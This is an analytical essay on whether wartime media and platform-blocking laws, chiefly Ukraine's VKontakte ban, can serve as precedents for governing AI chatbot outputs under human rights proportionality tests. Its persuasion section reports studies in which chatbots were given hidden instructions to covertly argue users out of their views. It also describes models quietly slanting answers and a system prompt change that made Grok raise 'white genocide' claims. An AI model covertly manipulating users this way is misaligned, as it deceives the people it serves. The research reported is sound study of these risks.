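# Wartime Media and Platform Laws as Precedents for Governing AI Outputs

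## Background: the threats these laws answered, and where a model's answers can be controlled

An information control law is a law or order that restricts who may publish, carry or receive information, on grounds of national security. Democracies used such laws in both world wars. Over the past decade, several democracies with hostile neighbors have used them again, and the laws now target social networks, messaging apps and websites as well as newspapers and television. Most of the examples come from Ukraine, the Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Taiwan and Israel.

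People now also go to AI models for news and explanation. Someone who wants to know who started a war can ask a chatbot. Engineers call the reply model output, a term that covers any text, image, sound or video a model produces in response to a request. Governments that fear hostile broadcasting have reason to fear hostile or manipulated model output too, and wartime media laws are the closest thing they have to a tested set of tools. Judging whether those tools fit requires knowing what the laws were for, how a model produces its answers, and what human rights law allows.

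### Four threats and four constitutional settings

Ukraine has fought Russia since 2014, and at full scale since February 2022, and its government treats Russian information operations as part of the war. Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels anyone can run anonymously, worries officials most. *Between Freedom and Censorship*, a study from the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS), reports that by 2024, 73 per cent of Ukrainians in one survey followed events there. Telegram's founder is Russian, which raises the fear that Russian services could obtain users' data. Those services have also used some channels to recruit young Ukrainians to burn army vehicles. But Telegram also carries missile and drone warnings that save lives. Ukraine legislates under martial law, during which its constitution permits limits on free speech that it would otherwise forbid. Parliament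 renews martial law for 90 days at a time. The 21st renewal, on 26 October 2026, extended it to 29 January 2027, as iPress reported in *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also name Russia as the threat, but they are not at war with it. Roughly a third of Latvia's people and more than a quarter of Estonia's speak Russian as their first language (the share in Lithuania is far smaller), and for decades many of them watched television made in Moscow. The three governments say that Russian state media use their broadcasts to this audience to justify the invasion of Ukraine, deny that the Baltic states are legitimate countries, and set the minority against the majority. All three countries joined the European Union in 2004 and must legislate within its rules. Those rules protect the free reception of television from other member states,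 with narrow exceptions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds national authorities when they apply EU law. Some of the restrictions in force in the three countries are EU sanctions, which the member states adopt jointly.

Taiwan's adversary is the People's Republic of China, which regards the island as its own territory. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items of Chinese origin online in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.69 million a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The bureau recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and Taipei Times (2026) reported that it described methods such as content farms, paid commenters working in more than 20 languages, and AI-generated video.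 During Chinese military exercises in April 2025, hackers took over more than a dozen accounts on PTT, a popular bulletin board, as part of a campaign that included false reports of a blockade of Taiwan's gas shipments. The counts are the bureau's own, "disputed" is a broad category, and Beijing has denied spreading disinformation. Despite the threat, Taiwan legislates as a peacetime democracy, having ended 38 years of martial law only in 1987. Article 23 of its constitution permits a law to limit rights only where necessary, for instance to avert an imminent crisis or maintain social order. Shortly after the government revoked the residence permit of a Chinese-born influencer over her alleged support for unification by force, a government minister, Lin Min-hsin, cited that article to argue that the constitution already allows limits on speech (Taipei Times, 2025).

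Israel's government names Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran as threats. It says that some broadcasters reveal troop positions or carry the enemy's message to audiences inside the country, and that Iranian operators pose as Israelis online to inflame political quarrels or recruit spies. Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. None of them mentions freedom of speech by name, and the Supreme Court has built the protection of speech through its judgments since 1953. Israel's founders declared a state of emergency in May 1948, days after independence, and successive parliaments have kept it in force. The military censor still works under regulations that the British issued in 1945.

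### Source rules, content rules and conduct rules

A source rule restricts a publisher or service because of who owns or controls it. One example is a ban on every television channel that the Russian state owns. Such a ban is easy to apply because a regulator needs only the ownership records and never has to judge a programme. But because the ban ignores content, it takes weather forecasts off the air along with war propaganda. Lawyers call this over-blocking, which means restricting lawful speech along with the speech the rule was aimed at.

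A content rule restricts a statement because of what it says. According to SCEEUS, Valeriy Zaluzhnyy, then commander of Ukraine's armed forces, issued an order at the start of the full-scale invasion listing militarily sensitive facts about troops and operations that nobody was to disclose. Somebody has to read each item and decide whether the rule covers it. That is fairly easy for the position of an air defence battery but not for "false information about the war". Much of the legal argument over content rules concerns cases like the second, where the official who decides what is false may also be the person under criticism.

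Conduct rules govern how information spreads or how a publisher presents it, whatever opinion it expresses. Examples include a duty to label AI-generated video and a ban on networks of fake accounts. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, many of them on Threads, that they suspected of belonging to a Chinese campaign to influence local elections. A rule against such accounts would apply equally if they had praised the government. Violations are hard to prove, however, because the evidence that one team runs 2,700 accounts is usually in the platform's login and device records, which neither the public nor a court sees unless somebody compels their release.

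Actual measures mix these types. A law may forbid a statement only when an outlet tied to a hostile state makes it, and an official may call a network "inauthentic" mainly because of its message. A law's name is therefore a worse guide to its type than whether the official must establish who owns the speaker, what the statement means, or how somebody spread it before acting.

### How a model comes to give an answer

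A chatbot runs on a large language model, which uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. Its answers depend partly on how the developer set those weights beforehand and partly on what happens in the seconds after a user types a question.

The developer first collects training data, the text and other material the model learns from before release, then adjusts the weights until the model predicts that material well. This stage, called pre-training, takes a very large amount of computing. If one account of a massacre appears ten times as often as another in the data, the model will tend to reproduce the more common one, whether it is common because it is true or because a state paid for the copies. The model learns poorly, or not at all, whatever the developer filters out at this stage.

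The developer then uses post-training to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. Staff write sample answers, people or other models rate the model's attempts, and the developer further adjusts the weights to make preferred replies more likely. At this stage, a model may learn to decline to name a particular massacre even though its training data described it at length. The model usually retains the knowledge, so users can sometimes get it with an indirect question.

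Once the model is finished, a company runs it in a service and supplies a system prompt before each conversation. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, such as to answer politely, not to give medical doses, or to treat certain topics with care. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had not asked about them. A change to the system prompt had caused this, without any retraining of the model.

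For questions about recent events, many services also run a web search and give the model the text of a few pages to write its answer from. Whoever decides which sites the search covers, and how it ranks them, can change the answer without changing the model. An output filter, which is separate software, may then check the reply and block or replace it before the user sees it or, in some services, moments afterwards. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, described answers on politically sensitive subjects that began to appear on screen and then vanished, which is consistent with a filter running slightly late.

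Finally, the answer reaches the user through an app that Apple or Google distributes and a network that a telecoms company runs. A state can order any of these companies to drop the service. Of the six points of control, this is the closest to traditional media law and the only one that leaves the model's answers unchanged for everyone else.

The table shows how quickly each point of control can be changed. Its last column matters because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, and a downloaded copy does not include all of the controls.

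| Point of control | Who holds it | Time to change it | Does it travel with a downloaded copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The developer | Months, for a new pre-training run | Yes |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | Days to weeks of further training | Yes, until the new holder retrains the model |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | No |
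| Web search | Whoever runs the service, and its search supplier | Minutes | No |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the service | Minutes for a list of banned terms, longer for a trained filter | No |
| App store or network | Store owners and telecoms companies, on a state's order | Hours to days; the model stays the same | Not applicable; the copy needs neither |

A government that wants a quick, reversible change will target the controls in the rows that take minutes. If it wants the change to last and to apply in every product that other firms build on the model, it will focus on the first two rows.

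Outsiders find it hard to tell which point of control produced a given answer. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's independent Oversight Board, a panel of experts that rules on the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests where the target governed a country with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent where the laws were restrictive. The Board sent its questions from Australia to models hosted mostly in the United States, so no local law required the refusals. It could not determine the cause, and listed skewed training data, the side effects of post-training and deliberate restriction as possible causes. The models' own explanations did not help, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders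 but then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles.

A model can also slant its answers without refusing, and a user who does not read closely may never notice. In a chapter of the report that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University generated opinion questions from news headlines. They asked OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek to argue each side, and used another model to judge which side each reply took. Neither system refused any request. But on 19 issues, when asked for a social media post arguing "no", both wrote one arguing "yes" 22 per cent of the time. Greene and Shapiro call this soft moderation. They attribute it to company design choices because they think training data probably differ little between large commercial models. That is a reasonable guess for two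 systems trained largely on the public web, but it remains an assumption because neither company publishes its training data. Both studies also reached the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any instruction or filter that a company adds only to its consumer app.

### What human rights law asks of a restriction

Courts and UN bodies judge most of these laws against two treaties. Article 19 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects much the same freedom in the 46 states of the Council of Europe, including Ukraine and the three Baltic states. Israel is a party to the ICCPR. Taiwan cannot join because the UN does not accept its ratification, so a 2009 statute made the covenant binding in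 Taiwan's domestic law, according to the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions.

Both treaties allow restrictions on speech, and both subject them to what lawyers call the proportionality test. It runs in three steps:

1. The restriction must be set out in law, clearly enough for people to know in advance what they may not do. An unpublished request from an official to a company fails here.
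2. It must serve an aim that the treaty lists. National security is on both lists; sparing a government embarrassment is on neither.
3. It must be necessary, and go no further than necessary. The authority has to show a real connection between the speech and the danger, and has to explain why a milder measure would not do.

Most cases are decided at the third step. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which international lawyers treat as the authoritative reading of Article 19, requires the state to show the precise nature of the threat and a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression in question. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction met a "pressing social need" and gives national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in judging that need. Article 10 also lets states license broadcasters but has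 no equivalent provision for newspapers. Its drafters, in 1950, had no reason to consider a machine that writes a different text for each reader.

Under the same comment, the right to hold an opinion, as distinct from expressing it, allows no exception or restriction. Article 20 of the ICCPR obliges states to prohibit propaganda for war, but a ban that relies on it must still pass the three steps, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

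A state in serious danger can restrict rights further through derogation, a formal notice that it is suspending part of its treaty duties. Under Article 15 of the European Convention, there must be a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must not breach the state's other international obligations. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains these conditions case by case. The state must also tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why. It can suspend freedom of expression in this way, but not a few other rights, such as the prohibition of torture.

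The Court gives governments wide latitude to decide whether an emergency exists, and it has never required that the emergency be short. But in *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021) it rejected a derogation. Armenia's government had declared an emergency in Yerevan in 2008 after election protests and stopped an opposition newspaper from publishing, and the Court held that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation. In two Turkish cases from 2018, the Court ruled that an emergency must not serve as a pretext for limiting political debate. It also scrutinises measures more strictly as a danger subsides. It asks whether ordinary law would have been enough and whether anyone kept the need for the measure under review.

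Judges first ask whether a measure passes the ordinary test under Article 10, and they consider the derogation only if the measure fails that test.

The states covered here are in different positions under these rules. Ukraine derogated in 2022 and narrowed its derogation in April 2024, removing the articles on discrimination and freedom of thought, among others, from the list of suspended rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Note of Information* (2024). Freedom of expression stayed on the list, as European Pravda reported in *Ukraine amends suspension of protection of certain rights under Council of Europe* (2024). Latvia and Estonia derogated during the COVID-19 pandemic and later withdrew their derogations, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022). The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Convention for the Protection of Human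 Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* lists no derogation notices from Baltic states between early 2024 and May 2026, so Article 10 applies in full to Baltic media restrictions from those years. When Israel ratified the ICCPR in 1991, it derogated only from Article 9, which concerns arrest and detention, so its long emergency gives it no extra room to restrict expression under Article 19.

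## When a media law is a good precedent for AI outputs

Articles 10 and 19 apply to a rule about chatbots just as they apply to a rule about television, but neither contains a list of devices that pass. The obvious way to defend a new restriction on model output is to point to a media restriction that courts have already accepted. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A state under information attack may restrict some media.
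2. AI outputs can do the same harm as those media.
3. Like harms justify like remedies.
4. So the state may restrict AI outputs in the same way.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. All three hold in some cases and fail in others.

### What an accepted media law proves

Both treaties list national security as a ground for restricting speech, so a state under information attack may clearly restrict some media. But under the proportionality test, a court approves one measure against one outlet or class of outlets, on evidence about one danger. A judgment upholding the removal of a channel that calls for war does not settle whether the state may remove a channel that mocks the defence minister. An official who cites that judgment in support of a rule on chatbots has to show that the two cases are alike in who is speaking, how many people are listening, what the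 speech leads them to do, and why a fine would not be enough.

The country matters too. Ukraine, with its derogation in force, may be able to defend a measure that would fail in Latvia.

### Whether chatbots do the same harm

Wartime speech rules guard against two different harms. The first can come from a single statement that gives the enemy a fact, such as the position of an air defence battery. The second builds up over time, as many statements can change what people believe about the war or whether they are willing to keep fighting.

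The comparison with media is sound for the disclosure of facts. A chatbot that reveals a military battery's position does the same damage as a newspaper that prints it, because one enemy reader is enough to cause the damage.

For persuasion, the comparison depends on evidence, and researchers now have a lot of it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest set of experiments. UK adults talked by text with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The manuscript gives 76,977 participants, but reading notes on the published article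 give 42,357, so the larger number probably counts some people more than once.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the strongest commercial models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

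Post-training mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing in pre-training added about 1.6 points, while two releases of GPT-4o that differed mainly in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best, and sent only that one. With this selection step, a model small enough for a laptop did at least as well as an earlier release of GPT-4o. Hackenburg stressed the point in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The small model's result matters for regulation because a hostile service could do the same with downloaded weights, and rules on the large companies would not reach it.

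The models persuaded mainly by making many claims that a reader could check. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who began by disagreeing. About 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, and a rule against false statements would not cover the other 70 per cent. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

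Models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that six commercial models outperformed crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The models led the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. This lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to a debater's pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, which suggests that the advantage comes from the volume of information. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

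Hostile services also want people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised, which would be useful to a foreign service looking for helpers. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so we can't infer from these results how many people would commit sabotage or desert.

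In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. In real life, somebody has to start the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separated receiving a message from accepting it. In their experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots running on models of that time persuaded about as well as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting a voter's attention, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still thought ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because few voters would choose to talk politics with a machine.

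Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service, recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. This shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions spread). A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden instructions had an effect of 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation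 had an effect of 21 points.

The hidden instructions had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Those who did changed their views only slightly, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some also noticed, as the group rated the service as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

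None of these experiments measured votes in a real election or took place in a country under bombardment. Velez and colleagues report that the war in Iran made up 0.7 per cent of conversations on their service, and that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in late September 2026. Someone in Kharkiv probably asks about the war far more often than someone in South Dakota. Velez and colleagues also changed only the system prompt, and they say that post-training or slanted sources might have a larger effect. None of the studies tested a chatbot that persuades by leaving things out.

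The UN Human Rights Committee requires a government that restricts speech to show a direct link between the speech and a threat. A single chatbot answer that reveals troop positions is enough to show that link. No experiment has yet shown such a link for a chatbot suspected of wearing down morale, though there is strong evidence that a long conversation on the subject would temporarily change some people's minds.

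### How a model differs from a broadcaster

Even if AI outputs did as much harm as the media a law was written for, the government would still have to show that the law's remedy works on a model and that no milder measure would be enough. A "written by AI" label is one milder measure, but it may achieve little, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded just as well when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Doubt about a chatbot's politics may achieve more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased.

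A ban on a channel works because the channel broadcasts the same statements to everyone, and a regulator can replay them in court. A model writes a new text for each request. Greene and Shapiro, in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, contrast this with search engines, which mainly filter and rank what other people have written. A regulator who objects to a chatbot's answer cannot ban it in the same way, because the next user may get a different one.

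Model answers are also private, which makes slanted ones harder to find, though not impossible. When a television station makes a serious error, its rivals usually report it the same day, but only the user sees a chatbot's answer. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the text, so auditors can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes.

No editor chooses the words of a chatbot's answer, either. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as a misleading product under consumer protection law. The American free speech group FIRE replies in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that engineers and users express themselves through a model much as writers and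 directors do through their work, and that the US constitution protects the result. American judges have faced that question in lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI. It matters less who the speaker is under the two treaties, which protect the right to receive information as well as the right to impart it, so a restriction on answers needs a justification even if nobody counts as the speaker.

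A licence covers a territory, but the same model weights can serve users in Riga and São Paulo at once. Viewers notice when a regulator closes a channel, but users can easily miss what a model omits because it still returns a fluent answer. Soft moderation is just as hard to notice, and its subjects differ by model. Greene and Shapiro found that GPT tended to avoid writing posts against free speech principles, while DeepSeek tended to avoid posts claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East.

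### Five questions for a borrowed rule

These differences suggest five questions to ask before a government applies a media rule to a model. None is a legal test by itself, but the answers show whether the rule would restrict a model more than it restricted a broadcaster.

1. Is there an identifiable source to which the rule can attach? A broadcaster has a licence holder. Behind a model's answer stand the developer, the company running the service, the websites it searched and the user who asked.
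2. Can outsiders see what the rule restricted? Journalists and courts cannot contest a restriction that they do not know about. FIRE wants American federal officials to disclose their contacts with chatbot companies about moderating content. That would reveal the request, but not which answers changed because of it.
3. Can the government undo the measure? A channel can return to air with its archive intact. Whether a model recovers as easily depends on the point of control.
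4. Does the measure stay inside the country?
5. Can a person whom the rule wrongly restricts find out and appeal? This is often the hardest to answer for a model, because the person who loses out may be a reader who never learns that a fuller answer existed.

### A ban on showing missile impact sites

A country under nightly missile attack might forbid anyone to publish where a missile landed until three days after the strike, because the enemy uses such reports to correct its aim. This case favours treating media law as a precedent for AI outputs because the harm comes from disclosure, the ban covers only a narrow kind of fact, and no official has to decide whether an opinion is false.

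A television channel breaks the rule by broadcasting live from a burning power station. The regulator knows whom to fine, because the channel has a licence and an editor who chose to air the pictures. The ban is public, and a presenter can tell viewers that the law prevents her from naming the place. On the fourth day the channel can show everything it filmed. The regulator has no power abroad, but that matters little, because the pictures come from inside the country and the enemy's analysts won't get them if domestic crews hold them back. A channel that disputes its fine can go to court, where a judge can watch the recording and decide whether anyone could have recognised the power station. Residents with phones will still publish some pictures, but the ban does well on all five questions.

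Suppose a wartime law bans publishing where missiles land, and a user asks a chatbot where last night's missiles landed. If the chatbot answers correctly, it found the location in a news report or a resident's post, or worked it out from a photograph the user uploaded. The ban already covers whoever published the report or post. Taking that page down is a milder measure than any rule about models, and the chatbot's search should then stop finding it. An order to the company that runs the chatbot could deal with uploaded photographs and pages that stay up, but no order can reach a model that the enemy has downloaded to its own computers.

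National borders also make these laws harder to apply to AI outputs than to television. If the company blocks an answer only for users in the country under attack, an enemy analyst abroad still gets it, but residents trying to learn whether a missile hit a relative's street do not. If the company blocks the answer everywhere, one government's secrecy rule applies to users in every country the service reaches, and the government firing the missiles can ask for its own rules to apply worldwide too.

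The television ban is acceptable in large part because it lasts only three days. An AI company can keep that limit only if it applies the ban through its search settings or an output filter, which it can switch off on the fourth day. If it instead trains the model to avoid impact sites, the model may become reluctant to discuss strike damage in general, and could still be reluctant years later when a war crimes investigator asks about it. Copies that people downloaded in the meantime would have the same fault.

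A resident who asks an AI about a strike would probably be told that no reliable information is available. In the first hour after the strike that might be true, so she could not tell whether the AI had been ordered to withhold information or had none. Auditors could compare answers given inside and outside the country, but they would have only three days to do it, and the answers would vary even without an order.

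The resident has no decision to appeal. The company does, but a lawsuit costs far more than a filter, and the company loses almost nothing by blocking too much. A local reporter also gets no notice if the chatbot's search results leave out a lawful article published on the fourth day. The government could fix part of this by requiring the chatbot to name the order that prevents an answer and say when it ends, and by making the company keep a record of what it blocked, without users' names, for a court to inspect. The resident would then have something to challenge, but if the order covered only users inside the country, she would still be waiting for her answer after the analyst abroad had received his.

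## Blocking foreign platforms, and blocking foreign models

The missile ban restricts one kind of fact, whoever publishes it. A blocking order cuts a country's users off from a whole service, usually because a hostile state owns or controls the company behind it, which makes the order a source rule. Blocking a service takes less judgement than removing a single post. An official only has to name the service and order internet providers to stop carrying it, whereas removing a post means finding it, showing that it breaks a rule and getting the platform to delete it. Removal does, however, leave everything else on the platform up. Providers often block a service by no longer translating its name, such as vk.com, into the numeric address of the machine behind it. The service keeps running abroad, and people can usually still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their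 traffic through another country.

Ukraine and Taiwan each blocked a popular platform whose owners had ignored official letters. Ukraine's block is nine years old, and researchers have studied it closely.

### Ukraine's decree against VKontakte

On 15 May 2017 Ukraine's President Petro Poroshenko signed a decree imposing sanctions on more than 400 Russian individuals and companies. They included the social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, the email service Mail.ru and the search company Yandex. The decree froze bank accounts, as sanctions usually do. It also ended telecommunications services to the companies, so Ukrainian internet providers had to block their websites. *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), a European Court of Human Rights decision on complaints from four users, recounts this history.

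Ukraine had no law on blocking websites, so the government relied on the Law on Sanctions, which parliament had passed in August 2014. The law lets the National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, act against foreign companies whose conduct creates a real or potential threat to national security. Sanctions on a whole sector need parliament's approval within 48 hours. Sanctions on named companies take effect once the president issues a decree. Poroshenko sanctioned named companies, so he didn't need approval from parliament or a judge.

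A sanctions decision must normally state how long it lasts, and Poroshenko's ran for three years. His successor, Volodymyr Zelensky, had said as a candidate that users should get alternatives before the state considered wholesale blocking, but in May 2020 he extended the sanctions for three more years. They were still in force when the Court ruled in March 2026.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) gave two main reasons for the block. It said Russian intelligence services were collecting Ukrainians' personal data and correspondence from the networks. It also counted more than 870 "anti-Ukrainian" groups, with about 9.5 million subscribers, and said some called for the overthrow of the state or gathered the positions of Ukrainian units. The networks had not responded to its requests to remove such material. The SBU had also prosecuted individuals, which was a narrower remedy but a slow one.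 Its 30 cases from 2016 produced 13 verdicts. Ukrainian officials destroyed the original file during the 2022 invasion to keep it out of Russian hands, so the judges in Strasbourg had to work from a summary.

In *Should Ukraine Drop Sanctions against Russian Tech Companies?*, a policy brief for the American organisation Freedom House, Kyryliuk criticises the decree's legal basis. The decree gave orders to "internet providers", a term that Ukrainian telecoms law did not use, and the Council's decisions bind only state executive bodies. Providers did not know the deadline for complying or who would pay. Months before the decree, Ukraine's information minister had said that a ban on Russian social media would lack a legal basis and that future leaders would find the precedent too tempting.

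Users struggled to challenge the decree in court. The administrative courts at first held that it concerned only the listed companies and so did not affect users' rights. In 2020, ruling on the extension, the Supreme Court accepted that the block interfered with users' freedom of expression, but found it proportionate because it was temporary and similar services remained available.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected all four complaints on 3 March 2026 without a general ruling on whether the ban was proportionate. A Belarusian living in Ukraine had not paid the fee for his appeal to the Supreme Court. A former officer, who had no account on either network, described only private contacts, and another man gave almost no details of his use. A human rights lawyer had the strongest case. He said he had lost his accounts, photographs and contacts, but the screenshots he sent the Court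 showed that he still used the accounts in 2019 and 2020. He also did not document any loss of clients, and he could use comparable services. The judges repeated that blocking a whole website is "an extreme measure", comparable to banning a newspaper or a television station, and added that the war might make exceptional choices necessary.

Poroshenko read too much into the decision when he later called it an argument for a law banning Telegram (Interfax-Ukraine, *ECHR decision on legality of blocking Russian social networks*, 2026). The Court relied on the fact that the lawyer could get round the block for free and without risk of punishment, and that VKontakte was not unique. A state that punished VPN use, or blocked a service with no real substitute, would have a weaker case. In an earlier case from Azerbaijan, the Court held that the existence of VPNs did little to excuse blocking a news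 publisher's own site.

### What the block did to VKontakte's users

VKontakte's Ukrainian audience shrank quickly. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cites a Ukrainian research group's count that the platform lost 3.7 million users in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. By the SBU's figures, VKontakte's Ukrainian users fell from 15.9 million to 5 million before the 2020 renewal. In a March 2019 survey quoted in *Under the Conditions of Non-Agenda Ownership* (2019), 10 per cent of Ukrainian adults used VKontakte and 50 per cent used Facebook.

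People leave social networks for many reasons, so a decline alone does not prove that the block caused it. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022) treated the ban as a natural experiment, because it applied in mainland Ukraine but not in Russian-occupied Crimea. The study compared how often users in Crimea and users living up to 50 kilometres north of its border posted on their own walls. Activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban, so Crimea could be used to estimate what mainland users would have done without it. The timing of the ban also surprised most users, which left them little chance to prepare.

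Golovchenko reports on The Journal of Politics blog (2021) that at least 90 per cent of the mainland users still logged in a month or more after the ban, but their daily activity fell sharply. He compared pro-Russian with pro-Ukrainian users, and people with few contacts in Russia with those embedded in Russian circles of friends. Posting by pro-Russian users fell at least as much as posting by pro-Ukrainian users, although pro-Russian users should have resisted the ban more if politics had decided who stayed. The comparison by social ties gave the same pattern. He concludes that ease of access drove the response. The few seconds it took to switch on a VPN for each visit were enough to send people to something more convenient.

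Censorship researchers, following the political scientist Margaret Roberts, call this friction, as opposed to fear of punishment. *Ban of Russian Social Media in Ukraine*, a master's thesis (Zenin, 2023), discusses the distinction and concludes that the ban achieved its aims but did little to help Poroshenko, who lost the next election.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Golovchenko thinks that most of those who kept logging in used a VPN, but some may not have needed one, because providers applied the ban days or weeks apart. In later tests that Kyryliuk cites, only 50 of 70 providers blocked more than half of the sanctioned sites. Second, wall posts record only what people wrote, so someone who kept reading Russian propaganda without posting would count as inactive.

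*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, a 2019 study by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko for NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, looked at people who stayed on VK after the ban. It covered more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles between May 2016 and June 2018. Posts in the sample fell from about 101,000 a day to 38,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network*. Among posts about ideology, the share that the researchers classed as pro-Russian propaganda rose from 26 to 32 per cent, while the share about Ukrainian news fell from 13 to 7 per cent. Accounts that posted about ideology had 197 friends on average before the ban and 501 afterwards.

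Dek and colleagues found that the conversation had become more one-sided, and they named radicalisation as a risk, but they did not measure whether anyone's opinions had changed. Euromaidan Press went further than the study when it called the remaining users "radicalized". The ideological accounts posted less than before, 1.6 times a day instead of four. If moderate users leave, the average opinion among those who remain becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

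The two studies also seem to disagree about who left. Dek and colleagues write that law-abiding, pro-Ukrainian users were among the first to go, whereas Golovchenko found that the ban affected both camps about equally. This may be partly because Golovchenko followed individuals near one border, while Dek and colleagues looked at subjects and groups across the country. Their evidence on groups is also weaker than it looks. Only eight of the 39 pro-Ukrainian groups on their list were still active, but just seven had gone silent after the ban. Four had stopped before it, and the other 20 had closed, been blocked or changed their subject. The list dated from the protests of 2013 and 2014, so many of the groups would probably have faded without the ban.

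Golovchenko names three conditions for a block to work elsewhere: it must really slow people down, they must have a similar service to move to, and the blocked service must already be well known, because otherwise the ban may advertise it. In the University of Copenhagen's *Ukraine fights Russian propaganda with censorship* (2022), he expected blocking to work as well for an autocracy as for a democracy defending itself, and predicted that a Russian ban on Facebook would succeed too.

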